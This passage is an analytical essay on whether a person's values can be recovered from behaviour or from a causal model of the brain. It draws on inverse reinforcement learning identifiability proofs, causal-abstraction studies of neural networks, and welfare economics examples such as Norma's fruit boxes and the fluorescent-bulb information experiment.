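Armstrong's remedy is to say much more about what the labels mean. Preferences are supposed to change more slowly than beliefs, so a new observation should have less effect on the "preferences" module. Sudden changes in preferences come with large personal crises, and red faces and shouting indicate anger. Each assumption rules out some possible labellings. Armstrong insists that people must supply these assumptions explicitly, because observation cannot provide more than white-box knowledge. He leaves open whether a few assumptions would be enough, or whether beliefs, preferences and biases are too entangled for even a long list to separate them.

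A causal model would show which module changes slowly, but not that the slow module should be called "preferences". The assumption that preferences change more slowly than beliefs does not always hold, since some beliefs, such as religious convictions, last longer than some preferences, such as a liking for a particular song.

### Whether the brain contains preferences to label

One commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that an agent must contain a part that deserves the label. If the algorithm has parameters a, b, c and d, the agent's preferences might be f(a, b, c, d), where f is not part of the algorithm and only onlookers compute it. Armstrong replied that f would then belong to another labelled model, in the onlookers' heads. The commenter later worked out that by "white box" Armstrong meant *any* program with the right behaviour. That includes a program that calculates the preferences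 and immediately deletes them, so some white box always has something to label. Armstrong confirmed this and agreed that preferences are a way people try to interpret an agent.

This answer does not help someone who has a causal model of a brain. A quantity that an analyst calculates and deletes is not one of the brain's own variables, which the model must contain. If the employee's preferences are f(a, b, c, d), researchers could know all four parameters perfectly and still have to choose f. One function might count only how she responds when calm, while another might average her calm and stressed responses.

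Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, defend a similar view about goals. They argue that measuring a system's goal-directedness only indicates how well an observer's formal model fits the system, whether the observer watches behaviour or probes internal states. Suppose a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese. It may want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. A researcher looking for the mouse's goal in its brain must first decide which of these descriptions to look for.

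An onlooker's function need not be arbitrary, though. Another comment on Armstrong's post gives the example of a hockey match, where it is much easier to explain what happens when the teams switch ends if we describe them as having preferences. The commenter expected an AI to find this description useful too. The reply was that human theory of mind may make the description simple for humans but not for other agents, and that this was worth testing empirically. Even if the commenter is right, the example only shows that *some* notion of preference is useful, because a description in which every player tries to bring about what they most dislike makes the same predictions.

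### The modeller and the assessor

Armstrong's film-scene example shows how much the wiring can contribute. The wheel and the nuts both raise the buyer's offer from £1 to £3, so their effects look identical from the outside.

Armstrong then gives the buyer two internal parts, a *modeller* and an *assessor*. Both receive the film and the question of what the bar is worth. The modeller sends the assessor a message listing the key variables, the assessor sends back a price, and the modeller outputs that price.

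After the wheel film, the message contains only the question, but the wheel still affects the price because the assessor also receives the film directly. After the nuts film, the message also contains a note saying whether the bar has nuts, and the price depends on the note. A researcher could confirm this by changing the note from "nuts" to "no nuts", which would lower the price from £3 to £1 even though the film showed nuts. After the wheel film there is no note to change, so the researcher would have to alter what the assessor receives from the film.

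Armstrong adds a normative assumption, α, to get from these routes to a judgement about values. Under α, any key variable that the modeller does not pass on is irrelevant to the agent's reward function. The effect of the wheel is therefore a bias, while the effect of the nuts is probably a taste.

He then describes a second agent with the same behaviour, in which the messages are the other way round.

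| Agent | Film | Price | What the message contains | Verdict under α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Wheel | £1 or £3 | Question only | Bias |
| Human-like | Nuts | £1 or £3 | Question and nuts | Probably taste |
| Reversed | Wheel | £1 or £3 | Question and wheel | Probably taste |
| Reversed | Nuts | £1 or £3 | Question only | Bias |

Armstrong agrees with the verdicts on the reversed agent, but says that he would not call it human.

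For each film, the internal data show only whether it affects the price through the message or directly. This distinguishes the two agents, which no experiment on their behaviour could do. The rule that only variables in the message can matter to the buyer comes from α. Someone who trusts gut reactions could adopt the opposite rule, that the message is a rationalisation and the assessor's direct response to the film shows what the buyer values. That rule would reverse all four verdicts, and no intervention on either agent would show which rule was correct.

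The example also relies on labels from the start, because Armstrong stipulates that terms such as "the modeller" and "the movie" mean what they seem to mean. α implies that variables missing from the message do not matter, but it does not imply that variables in the message do matter, which is why Armstrong calls the nuts only "likely" a preference. Suppose a buyer sees the wheel stop at £100, wrongly concludes that the bar must be a luxury brand, and includes the number in the message. Most people would call that a mistake, but it could not be identified as one using α.

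### Several causal accounts can pass the same tests

Armstrong could stipulate that his agent has two parts. But a human brain has around 87 billion neurons, and someone would have to decide which of them make up the modeller. This would be a purely factual matter if only one grouping passed every intervention test. Researchers can check whether that happens in artificial neural networks, where they can easily record and set the activity of every artificial neuron.

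In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute it. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

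Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85, each of which could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then used *interchange interventions* to test where the network might be carrying out two candidate algorithms. In each test, they ran the network on two inputs, copied the activity of some neurons from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

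The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. The number of matches fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, but only up to about four gates. These results are hard to extrapolate to brains, which are far larger but also do far more with the same neurons.

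Méloux and colleagues consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics with different underlying entities but the same predictions, and an engineer may be content with any explanation that allows prediction and control. That attitude is harder to accept when the aim is to learn someone's values, because if one successful account of a brain includes the number on the wheel in the modeller's message and another omits it, α will lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

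In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result. Neural networks usually spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers use a mathematical map to translate the neurons' activity into the variables of an algorithm. If this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task, and the match passes every interchange intervention. The theorem assumes, among other things, that no layer of the network loses information about the input.

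Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that could not perform the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They tested an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. With a complicated enough map, it passed 100 percent of the intervention tests on language models whose weights were still random. On a task about whether pairs of objects match, an algorithm passed over 80 percent of the tests on untrained networks. These networks had learned nothing, so the maps themselves must have produced much of this success. The maps' accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in their training data.

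Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that such matches are genuine but often explain nothing. They imagine scientists who can record and alter brain activity without limit, and agree with many earlier authors that these scientists might still be far from understanding thought. In their view, a good account should also predict what the system will do with new kinds of input. If we think a child uses a general algorithm to tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces match in the same way, she should also succeed with arrows. A contrived map would probably fail such a test, as the map trained on one set of names did. They add that the right restrictions on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and may depend on what we want the explanation to do.

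Many researchers avoid complicated maps by allowing only linear ones, which can rotate and stretch the pattern of activity but not bend it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also mislead. They tested the absurd hypothesis that a language model chooses a singular or plural verb based on the subject's gender, as if "the man" took "is" and "the woman" took "are". One direction in the model's activity distinguished masculine from feminine subjects, and an unrelated direction controlled the verb. A linear map could combine the two, so that copying over the subject's gender also pushed the verb towards the plural. The interventions had strong effects on held-out sentences, so testing on more examples of the same kind did not expose the error.

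In the same paper, a more plausible hypothesis, that a language model uses an internal signal to carry the one when it adds numbers such as 27 and 64, also passed intervention tests. The researchers found what looked like this signal in Llama 3.1 8B and could use it to change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions of activity that contained it, the model still solved 98.8 percent of such sums, compared with 99.1 percent before. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the simplest explanation is that the model was not using the signal.

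In working language models, too, more than one group of neurons can control the same choice. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three models two-step questions. In one, the intermediate step was Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the answer was Scar, the villain. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with activity from the question about the intermediate step. This often made the model favour the intermediate step ("Simba") over the answer ("Scar"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. So even when changing some neurons changes a choice, those neurons may not be the only place where the brain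 or network makes it.

Extra assumptions can reduce the ambiguity. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can recover a simplified causal model of a system when many of the system's small parts do similar jobs, as genes and neurons often do. Researchers can also discard accounts that fail on new inputs or rely on signals the system does not need. None of this involves judging what anyone ought to want. However, even if these methods left only one account of the employee's brain, it would still describe the wiring, and we would need something like α to learn her values from it.

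### Changing one thing at a time

Interventions on real people are seldom as exact as those described so far. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, an intervention can show that X causes Y only if it changes Y only through X. Giving the employee an hour instead of thirty seconds fails this test as an intervention on her stress. It calms her, but it also gives her time to read the leaflet, remember an unpaid bill or get bored. If she now chooses the pension, any of these could be the reason.

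Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* if it changes several variables at once, and *soft* if it influences a variable without fixing its value. In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both, and that researchers had no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. Experimenters can hold other factors fixed across large groups, but this does not show what caused one person's choice.

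A simulated brain would solve much of this problem, because researchers could change the employee's stress without changing the deadline, or extend the deadline while keeping her stress high. This would show how much each change contributes to her own choice.

Even an experiment with no random error and no hidden causes would not solve the problem of vague variables. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, gives the example of "impaired concentration", which may mean that someone's mind goes blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off topic. These have different causes and effects, so there may be no single variable called "concentration" for a researcher to set. Medicine has a similar problem with total cholesterol, as *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* explains. Total cholesterol includes HDL, which protects against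 heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. An instruction to set the total to a certain level is ambiguous because different mixtures give the same total but affect the heart differently.

Even the result of switching something off can be ambiguous. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons in a small language model to zero, and the model's preference for the correct capital city over a wrong one fell by 27 percent. Almost nothing changed when Yavuz instead gave the neurons the values they had while the model answered other questions about capitals. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so the drop came from removing a constant signal that the model relied on, not information about the answer. Researchers who "switched off" stress in a simulated brain would likewise have to choose between silencing the relevant neurons and giving them the activity they have on an ordinary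 day.

The label "calm" has the same difficulty. An employee could be calm because she is drowsy or because she has been reassured, and if she is drowsy she might tick whichever box comes first. Even if researchers simulated both states exactly, she might choose differently in each. There would then be no single answer to what she would choose if she were calm until someone specified which kind of calm.

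## Assumptions under which interventions identify values

Even if researchers settle on one kind of calm and can produce it exactly, the employee's choices in that state still fit every reward function, because nothing yet limits how she might turn values into choices. Several papers add assumptions about that step and prove that one or two well-chosen interventions can then recover an agent's reward function or expose a particular bias. The significance of each proof depends on its assumptions about whatever the intervention leaves unchanged.

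### Comparing one person in two conditions

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a noisily optimal agent, whose mistakes become rarer as the difference between the options grows. Let Q(s, a) be everything the agent expects to gain, now and later, by taking action a in situation s. The log-odds of choosing a over b (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are then

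log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / λ,

where λ measures the amount of noise. The noise actually helps the observer. Someone who always picks the best option reveals only which option that is, but the frequencies of a noisy chooser also reveal how much better it is.

Even so, watching the agent in one environment leaves a lot open. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and any function h that assigns a number to each situation. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function produces this policy and makes h(s) the total value of being in situation s:

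R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + h(s) − γ E[h(s′) | s, a].

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to the next period relative to this one, and the last term is the expected value of h in the next situation, s′. Since h is arbitrary, the observer can shift value between the present and the future without changing the predicted choices. With 10 situations and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find, but the choice frequencies supply only 20 independent numbers. They leave the 10 values of h, one for each situation, undetermined.

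The employee's choice is a small example. Suppose that, compared with the cash, the pension is worth d to her right away and V later. If λ is 1, the log-odds of choosing the pension are d + γV. In an ordinary week her discount factor is 0.9 and the log-odds are 0.5, so she picks the pension in about 62 percent of simulated runs. Under pressure her discount factor falls to 0.5 and the log-odds fall to 0.1, or about 52 percent. Either result alone fits any value of V, but together they give two equations:

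d + 0.9V = 0.5
d + 0.5V = 0.1

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.4V = 0.4, so V = 1 and d = −0.4. Paying into the pension is mildly unpleasant for her, but the later payoff makes up for it.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. If two noisily optimal agents have the same reward function, and their environments or discount factors differ in the right way, at most one reward function fits both agents' behaviour, apart from a constant added to every reward. Adding this constant never changes a choice.

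The subtraction only works if d and V are the same in both equations. This is the *invariance assumption* that an intervention changed the planner or the environment but not the reward function. In the theorem, this is the condition that both agents "face the same reward function".

Suppose instead that pressure also lowers her immediate liking for the pension by an unknown amount δ, perhaps because the form is more of a chore when she is rushed. The second equation becomes d − δ + 0.5V = 0.1, and subtraction gives only

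0.4V + δ = 0.4.

Now any value of V fits.

| Later value, V | Immediate value, d | Drop under pressure, δ | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.3 | −0.4 | She cares a great deal about her old age, and pressure makes signing up less unpleasant |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | She cares about her old age, and pressure makes her discount it |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | The later payoff means nothing to her, but she likes the feeling of saving, less so when rushed |
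| −1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | She would rather not have the pension later, but she enjoys signing up for it |

All four rows produce the same choices in both conditions, so we can't distinguish them from the choice data. The data are no worse than before, so the earlier identification must have depended on the invariance assumption.

An unnoticed change in the planner causes a similar problem. If pressure also doubles the noise, the correct answer is V = 0.75 and d = −0.175, and researchers who miss this will overestimate how much she cares about her old age. They need to know how much the intervention changed her discount factor and that it changed nothing else.

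They also need to agree that the discount factor is part of the planner. Someone who thinks people can reasonably care less about their later years would put the discount factor in the reward function. On that view, the fall from 0.9 to 0.5 is a change in her values, and the invariance assumption is false even when δ is zero.

### How different the conditions must be

Two conditions are not always enough, and it is hard to tell from the condition in the original theorem whether a given pair will do. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent calculation. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be tables of the probabilities that the action leads from each situation to each other situation, in the first and second conditions. Let I be the identity matrix. Stack the blocks

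(I − γ₁T₁ₐ   I − γ₂T₂ₐ)

for all the actions on top of one another. With n situations, researchers can recover the reward function up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank counts the independent constraints. There are 2n unknowns, one for the value of each situation in each condition, and the harmless constant accounts for the one that remains free.

An intervention that changes just the discount factor can identify a person's values only if the available actions lead to sufficiently different futures. If taking cash and taking a pension led to the same old age, for example, the weight she gave to old age would not affect her choice.

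Researchers can't identify some rewards, however many conditions they test. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any situation that includes a variable that changes independently of the person's actions, such as the weather. The employee may love or hate sunshine, but because she can't affect the weather, a reward for sunshine adds the same amount to all her options. Not knowing this reward doesn't make predictions of her choices less accurate, but it would matter to anyone who could change the weather for her.

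Identifying values also depends on precise measurement. In the example, the researchers divide the difference in log-odds by the difference in discount factors, which is 0.4, so an error of 0.05 in the log-odds changes V by 0.125. If the two discount factors were 0.9 and 0.88, the same error would change V by 2.5, more than enough to reverse its sign. According to both papers, small errors can undermine identification when the equations are nearly redundant.

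Rolland and colleagues also show that the reward function is easier to identify if it can only be a weighted sum of a few chosen features. But the choice of features is a further assumption about what a person could value. If the list contains only money now and money later, researchers will have to explain any pleasure the employee takes in being prudent as a taste for one or the other. Predicting behaviour can require less than identifying the reward function. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward function that fits two agents also produces the best behaviour in a third environment, even if that function is not the agents' own.

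### Inferring beliefs and values together

So far the researchers have known what the employee believes. Suppose now that they don't, and that V is what the pension would be worth to her multiplied by the probability she assigns to its paying out. If she is certain it will pay out and it would be worth 1 to her, V is 1. If she thinks it has an even chance of paying out and it would be worth 2 to her, V is also 1. Her choices are the same in both cases at every discount factor, so the researchers can't tell the cases apart by changing the discount factor.

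Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this problem in machine learning and in the branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. They count the unknowns when an observer has to infer the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs together. With n situations and k actions, the observer has to infer 1 + n(k − 1) + n²k unknowns from the n(k − 1) numbers in the policy. For 10 situations and 2 actions, that means inferring 211 unknowns from 10 numbers.

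Researchers therefore assume either a person's beliefs or her rewards, then infer the other. A common assumption is *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This may be reasonable for someone who has made the same decision hundreds of times, but it is less plausible for choosing a pension plan, which most people do only once or twice. Researchers can also assume the rewards. One group inferred what professional tennis players believe about where to serve by assuming that a server cares only about winning the game. The employee's rewards are harder to assume because no rules define what she is trying to achieve.

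Another method is to assume that the reward for one action, the "anchor", is known in every situation. For example, a study of people who read serial fiction set the reward for quitting to zero. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, although the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust point out that one could always set each reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person chooses that action. This is the formula above with λ at 1 and h at zero, and it treats how often people do something as a measure of how much they enjoy it.

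Even the noise can be interpreted in more than one way. In the economic models, choices look random because people respond to considerations that the observer can't see, so the apparent noise reflects what they want. Machine learning researchers often get the same formula by giving the agent a direct preference for varying its actions. Others treat departures from the best option as errors. An observer who sees the employee take the cash in 38 percent of runs could therefore interpret those choices as good decisions, expressions of a taste for variety, or errors.

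### Exposing a bias with forced failures

Biechy and colleagues, whose simulated gamblers were described earlier, identify a bias instead of a reward function. They proved that choices alone cannot distinguish a gambler with a fixed distortion from an accurate gambler playing different machines. For any test that uses only choices, the chance of calling the accurate gambler biased and the chance of calling the biased gambler accurate add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

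The distortion can reverse his ranking of the machines. In one simulation, the gambler saw 30 percent of wins as wins and 80 percent of losses as wins, so the worst machine looked best to him. To an observer, he would appear to be steadily playing his favourite machine. Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers on 20,000 gamblers with a milder distortion, each playing up to 800 rounds. The classifiers scored 0.500, but an observer who could also see the payoffs learned to tell the gamblers apart.

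Confirmation bias may cost the gambler a lot, and forced losses can expose it. In one set of 4,000 simulated runs, 1,824 gamblers with this bias got stuck on a machine that won half the time, even though another won 80 percent of the time. An observer who trusted their choices would conclude that they liked the worse machine best.

The theorem about forced losses applies when the gambler is already confident enough in a machine and his bias suppresses losses strongly enough. Some finite run of losses will then distinguish him from an accurate gambler with any desired reliability. In the main test, the general formula gave 260 rounds as a sufficient length, but the simulations needed only 16 or 27. Letting the gambler choose freely took longer, but an accurate gambler suffered about 10 forced losses instead of 16 because he soon left the rigged machine.

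These numbers come from an extreme case. With the settings Biechy and colleagues used, the biased gambler starts out expecting the machine to win five times in six, and at that level of confidence he recognises fewer than one loss in 3,000. Someone who makes excuses for only some of his losses would be much harder to detect. When they weakened the bias far enough, 600 rounds did not always reveal it.

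The table shows what they established for each kind of bias.

| | Fixed distortion | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watching choices only | Undetectable | Unknown |
| Forcing losses | Undetectable if the gambler never mistakes a loss for a win; otherwise forced losses make a difference, but nobody has calculated how large | Detectable if the bias and the initial confidence are strong enough |

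The undetectable gambler in the bottom row would miss some forced wins, which would expose him, but the method only allows forced losses. The observer therefore needs a good guess about the bias before designing the test.

The method also assumes that every gambler wants only to win and that the forced losses don't change this. A real person who loses 16 times in a row may get bored or suspect that the machine is rigged. Biechy and colleagues accept that such a run would be too disruptive in practice, and they say that experimenters would need controls to separate changes in belief from fatigue, annoyance and distrust. They have not tested the procedure on people, and they want to prohibit made-up outcomes, which would rule it out for real users.

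### Finding what a choice aims at

Interventions can also help separate what someone wants for its own sake from what they want as a means. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

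Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The researchers intervene on *mechanisms*, the rules that connect one variable to another, and give the mouse a chance to learn about each change. If they make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from the one it chose, a mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left, so the direction it chooses counts as a decision.

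One can test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by cutting the connection between position and cheese, so that the mouse is equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, position was only a means to getting cheese. The mouse responds to changes in where the cheese is, and no later variable in the model explains this, so the procedure labels getting the cheese as the mouse's utility.

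We could also apply the same test to the employee. Suppose a new law gave all retired people the same income, whatever they had saved, and she understood this. If she then stopped caring how her contributions affected her pension balance, we would have some reason to think she had wanted the balance only for the income.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that the agent makes the best possible choice, by its own utility, after every intervention, which rules out biases. An employee who went on watching her balance and adjusting her contributions out of habit would break this assumption, and the procedure would wrongly label the balance as something she values for its own sake. The invariance assumption is part of the same premise, since the agent must keep the same utility in each new situation. A mouse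 that lost its appetite on very slippery ice would violate it, because its utility would have changed.

The labels also depend on which variables the researchers include. If the model omits a utility variable, the procedure labels that variable's direct causes as utilities instead. For example, if the model omits hunger, the procedure labels cheese as the mouse's goal, but if the researchers add hunger, cheese may turn out to be a means of relieving it. The procedure checks only whether behaviour changes, not in which direction, so a mouse equally skilled at avoiding cheese would produce the same arrows in the diagram.

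Using this method on a simulated brain raises another difficulty. The mouse can learn about each change over many trials, but a brain that researchers restart from the same moment remembers none of its earlier runs. The researchers would have to tell the employee about the change, and if she didn't react, it could be because she didn't care or because she didn't believe them.

### Learning the labels from someone who knows them

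If a model had separate, correctly labelled variables for what a person wants and what they believe, researchers could change one without changing the other. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built such a model for simulated pedestrians in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. Each pedestrian walks to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class, and has fixed preferences among them. All the places are open, but some pedestrians believe that certain ones are closed. A neural network uses a pedestrian's earlier walks and the start of the current one to estimate preferences and beliefs separately. It then predicts the destination from those estimates and the current path.

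Changing the two estimates had the expected effects. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a hand-made profile for another activity, the predicted probability of places suited to that activity rose by an average of 34 percentage points. When they set the estimated belief about the pedestrian's actual destination to "closed", the model usually gave that destination a lower probability.

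However, Doering and colleagues taught the network the difference between preferences and beliefs by training it on the true preferences and beliefs of every simulated pedestrian, which they knew because they had written the simulator. They explicitly do not claim that behaviour alone would identify these variables. Even with this training, the network was not good at recognising false beliefs. It scored 33 percent at the end of training on a measure that combines how many of the believed closures it found with how often its reports of closures were right.

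Removing the part of the model that represents beliefs changed the accuracy of its predictions by less than one percentage point. Researchers who judged models only by how well they predict destinations would therefore have had little reason to include beliefs. The simulator provided the correct labels, but labels for a real person would have to come from another source, such as what people say about themselves, and someone would have to decide when to trust those reports.

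### What kind of claim the invariance assumption is

There is a good case for treating the invariance assumption as an ordinary empirical claim. The theorem of Cao and colleagues allows for cases where no single reward function fits both conditions, which would show that at least one of the assumptions was wrong. The employee's two conditions provide no such test, because some pair of values for V and d will nearly always fit both, but a third condition would. If V is 1 and d is −0.4, her log-odds at a discount factor of 0.7 should be 0.3. If they are 0.8 instead, something other than her discount factor has changed.

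Economists rely on predictions of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe a study that modeled the Danish car market. It estimated buyers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars, then used them to predict the effects of lower taxes. If Denmark cut the tax and people bought quite different cars from those predicted, that would be evidence against the model.

But a successful prediction would not settle what the employee values. The row of the earlier table in which the later payoff means nothing to her also gives log-odds of 0.3 in the third condition if δ is 0.2 there, and it matches every prediction if δ equals 0.9 minus the discount factor. On this account, saving appeals to her less and less as the pressure rises. Most scientists would prefer the account with a constant reward function because it is simpler. Simplicity is a good reason to choose an account for prediction, but a weaker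 reason to draw a conclusion about what she wants, since a preference for simplicity can also favour absurd decompositions. A causal model could show whether her immediate liking for the pension had changed, but only after someone had identified the variable that represents it.

One response is to make invariance true by definition. We could define a person's values as whatever stays the same when her information, deadlines and moods change. This fits the way people often talk, since we expect values to outlast a bad mood. It also means that nobody has to check whether an intervention changed her values, because anything it changed would not count as one of them.

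What stays the same depends on which changes we consider. If these include severe depression or brain surgery, very little may stay the same, perhaps only a liking for sugar and warmth. The definition also seems to exclude values that depend on circumstances, such as wanting company when lonely. We could include these by describing the constant value as "company when lonely, solitude otherwise". But then we could also say the employee constantly values "the pension when calm, cash when rushed", and no change in behaviour would count as a bias.

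Others will see a normative assumption here, because the question is which of her reactions should count. Two people could agree about every log-odds in every condition and still disagree about whether her dislike of the form under pressure is a distortion to ignore or a real burden to her. This matters in the Danish study, which concluded that lower taxes on new cars, combined with higher taxes on petrol, would make most citizens better off. Predicting sales required only a function that kept working when the taxes changed. The conclusion about welfare also required assuming that this function measures what is good for the buyers, which sales figures can't show.

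I would therefore treat "the same function predicts her choices in both conditions" as an empirical claim and "that function represents her values" as a normative one.

The normative part is easy to overlook when everyone agrees on it. Hardly anyone thinks a higher interest rate changes how much the employee cares about her old age, so few people would object to comparing her choices at two interest rates. A drug that lifts her mood is more controversial. If she saves more after taking it, some will say it let her act on what she already wanted, and others will say it gave her new wants.

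## Changing what the person knows

Few people would say that learning an accurate fact about pensions changes the employee's values, so the invariance assumption is easier to accept for information than for a drug that lifts her mood. Information can also separate two explanations that changing her discount factor could not. She may be certain of a payout worth 1 to her, or she may believe she has a 50% chance of one worth 2. Suppose she learns that the government guarantees the payout. V, the pension's apparent value to her, stays at 1 if she was already certain, but rises to 2 if she had doubts, making her keener to save.

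This works only if she believes the guarantee and if hearing about it changes nothing else that affects her choice. If both conditions hold and she switches from cash to the pension, she first chose cash because she had doubts about the payout.

### Mistakes about means

The economist B. Douglas Bernheim gives the example of Norma, who can have a red box, which contains apples, or a yellow box, which contains pears. She once looked inside both but now misremembers the pears as bananas. She likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears, so she takes the yellow box and ends up with pears. If she looked again, she would take the red one.

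Bernheim calls Norma's ranking of the fruits a *direct judgement*, because in this example she cares about the fruits for their own sake. Her choice of box is an *indirect judgement*, because she cares about the boxes only for what they contain. Her choice before looking shows she prefers bananas to apples, and her choice afterwards shows she prefers apples to pears. Together, the choices reveal her ranking of all three fruits, as long as looking did not change her tastes and she picks what she likes better.

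According to Bernheim, economists have found many reasons to doubt people's indirect judgements but none to doubt their direct ones. He argues that when a critic claims people like something too much, the claim is usually about a misjudged consequence, and otherwise reflects the critic's different idea of a good life. Bernheim therefore proposes that economists defer to a person's direct judgements, and to her indirect judgements when she has correct information. His reasons, which don't come from an experiment, are that it is her life and that only she can feel how it goes.

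In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that many real choices involve direct judgements. He points out that apples are hardly an ultimate goal. Norma probably wants them because they taste good or are healthy, and she could be wrong about either. She may want a good snack as a means to a good afternoon, and a good afternoon as a means to a good life. If only "a good life" counts as an end, an official could promise to respect everyone's ends and still overrule almost anything they chose. If more specific aims count, some are hard to classify. Someone who prefers a short, exciting life to a long, safe one may be stating an end or misjudging what would make their life go well.

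Bernheim anticipates part of this. He says that if Norma ultimately wants a pleasant experience, fruit is only a means to it, but she knows apples and pears well enough to judge what eating them will be like. Sunstein replies that people often lack this familiarity, and that knowing what you like while you are having it is different from predicting what you will like. His point is stronger for pensions than for fruit, because the employee has no experience of being old.

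How researchers interpret a change of mind therefore depends on what they have classed as an end. Suppose the employee reads that people with larger pensions are no happier at eighty, and she switches to the cash. If she was saving to be happy, the fact corrected a mistake about means. If she valued security for its own sake, reading the fact may have led her to give up one of her ends.

Experiments can at least show which beliefs an attitude depends on. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, researchers used language models to ask people about a deeply held political attitude and the belief they considered central to it. Each person then read a factual argument against that belief, a factual argument against another relevant belief they had not mentioned, or a placebo text. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they targeted, and the effects persisted a week later. But rebutting the central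 belief changed the attitude more, and for longer. If someone's attitude hardly changes when a belief weakens, the attitude probably depends mostly on something else, which could be something the person values for its own sake or another belief that nobody has challenged.

### Using informed choices as the benchmark

Economists have used this idea to estimate how much ignorance costs consumers. Compact fluorescent bulbs used a quarter of the electricity of incandescent ones and lasted much longer, but in 2010 Americans had put them in only 28 percent of the sockets that could take them. People may have disliked fluorescent bulbs or not known how much money they could save.

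*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) reports an online experiment with 1,533 participants. Each had $10 to spend on either one fluorescent bulb or a pack of four incandescents. Most chose between the two at 15 pairs of prices, read two screens of information, and then chose at the same 15 pairs again. The researchers picked one of the 30 choices at random and shipped those bulbs, so any choice could determine what a participant received. The treatment group read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, including electricity, and had to work out the $40 difference in a quiz. The control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings.

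The cost information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescents, by an average of $2.30. When both packages cost the same, it raised the share choosing the fluorescent bulb by 12 percentage points, to about 77 percent, so nearly a quarter of the treatment group still preferred incandescents.

Allcott and Taubinsky then treated the informed choices as correct and the change in each person's valuation as a measure of their earlier mistake. On this basis, the best subsidy for fluorescent bulbs would be about $3. If ignorance and inattention were the only problems, a ban on incandescents would do more harm than good, because many people still wanted incandescents once they were informed.

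These conclusions about welfare require the information to be what Allcott and Taubinsky call a "pure nudge", meaning that it tells everyone what they did not know, draws their full attention to energy costs, and has no other effect. The researchers treat this assumption as an approximation and call it "perhaps the greatest weakness of this approach". One worry is that participants guessed that the researchers wanted them to buy fluorescent bulbs. To make this harder to guess, the researchers also told some of the treatment group that these bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. This subgroup's choices did not differ significantly from those of the rest of the treatment group.

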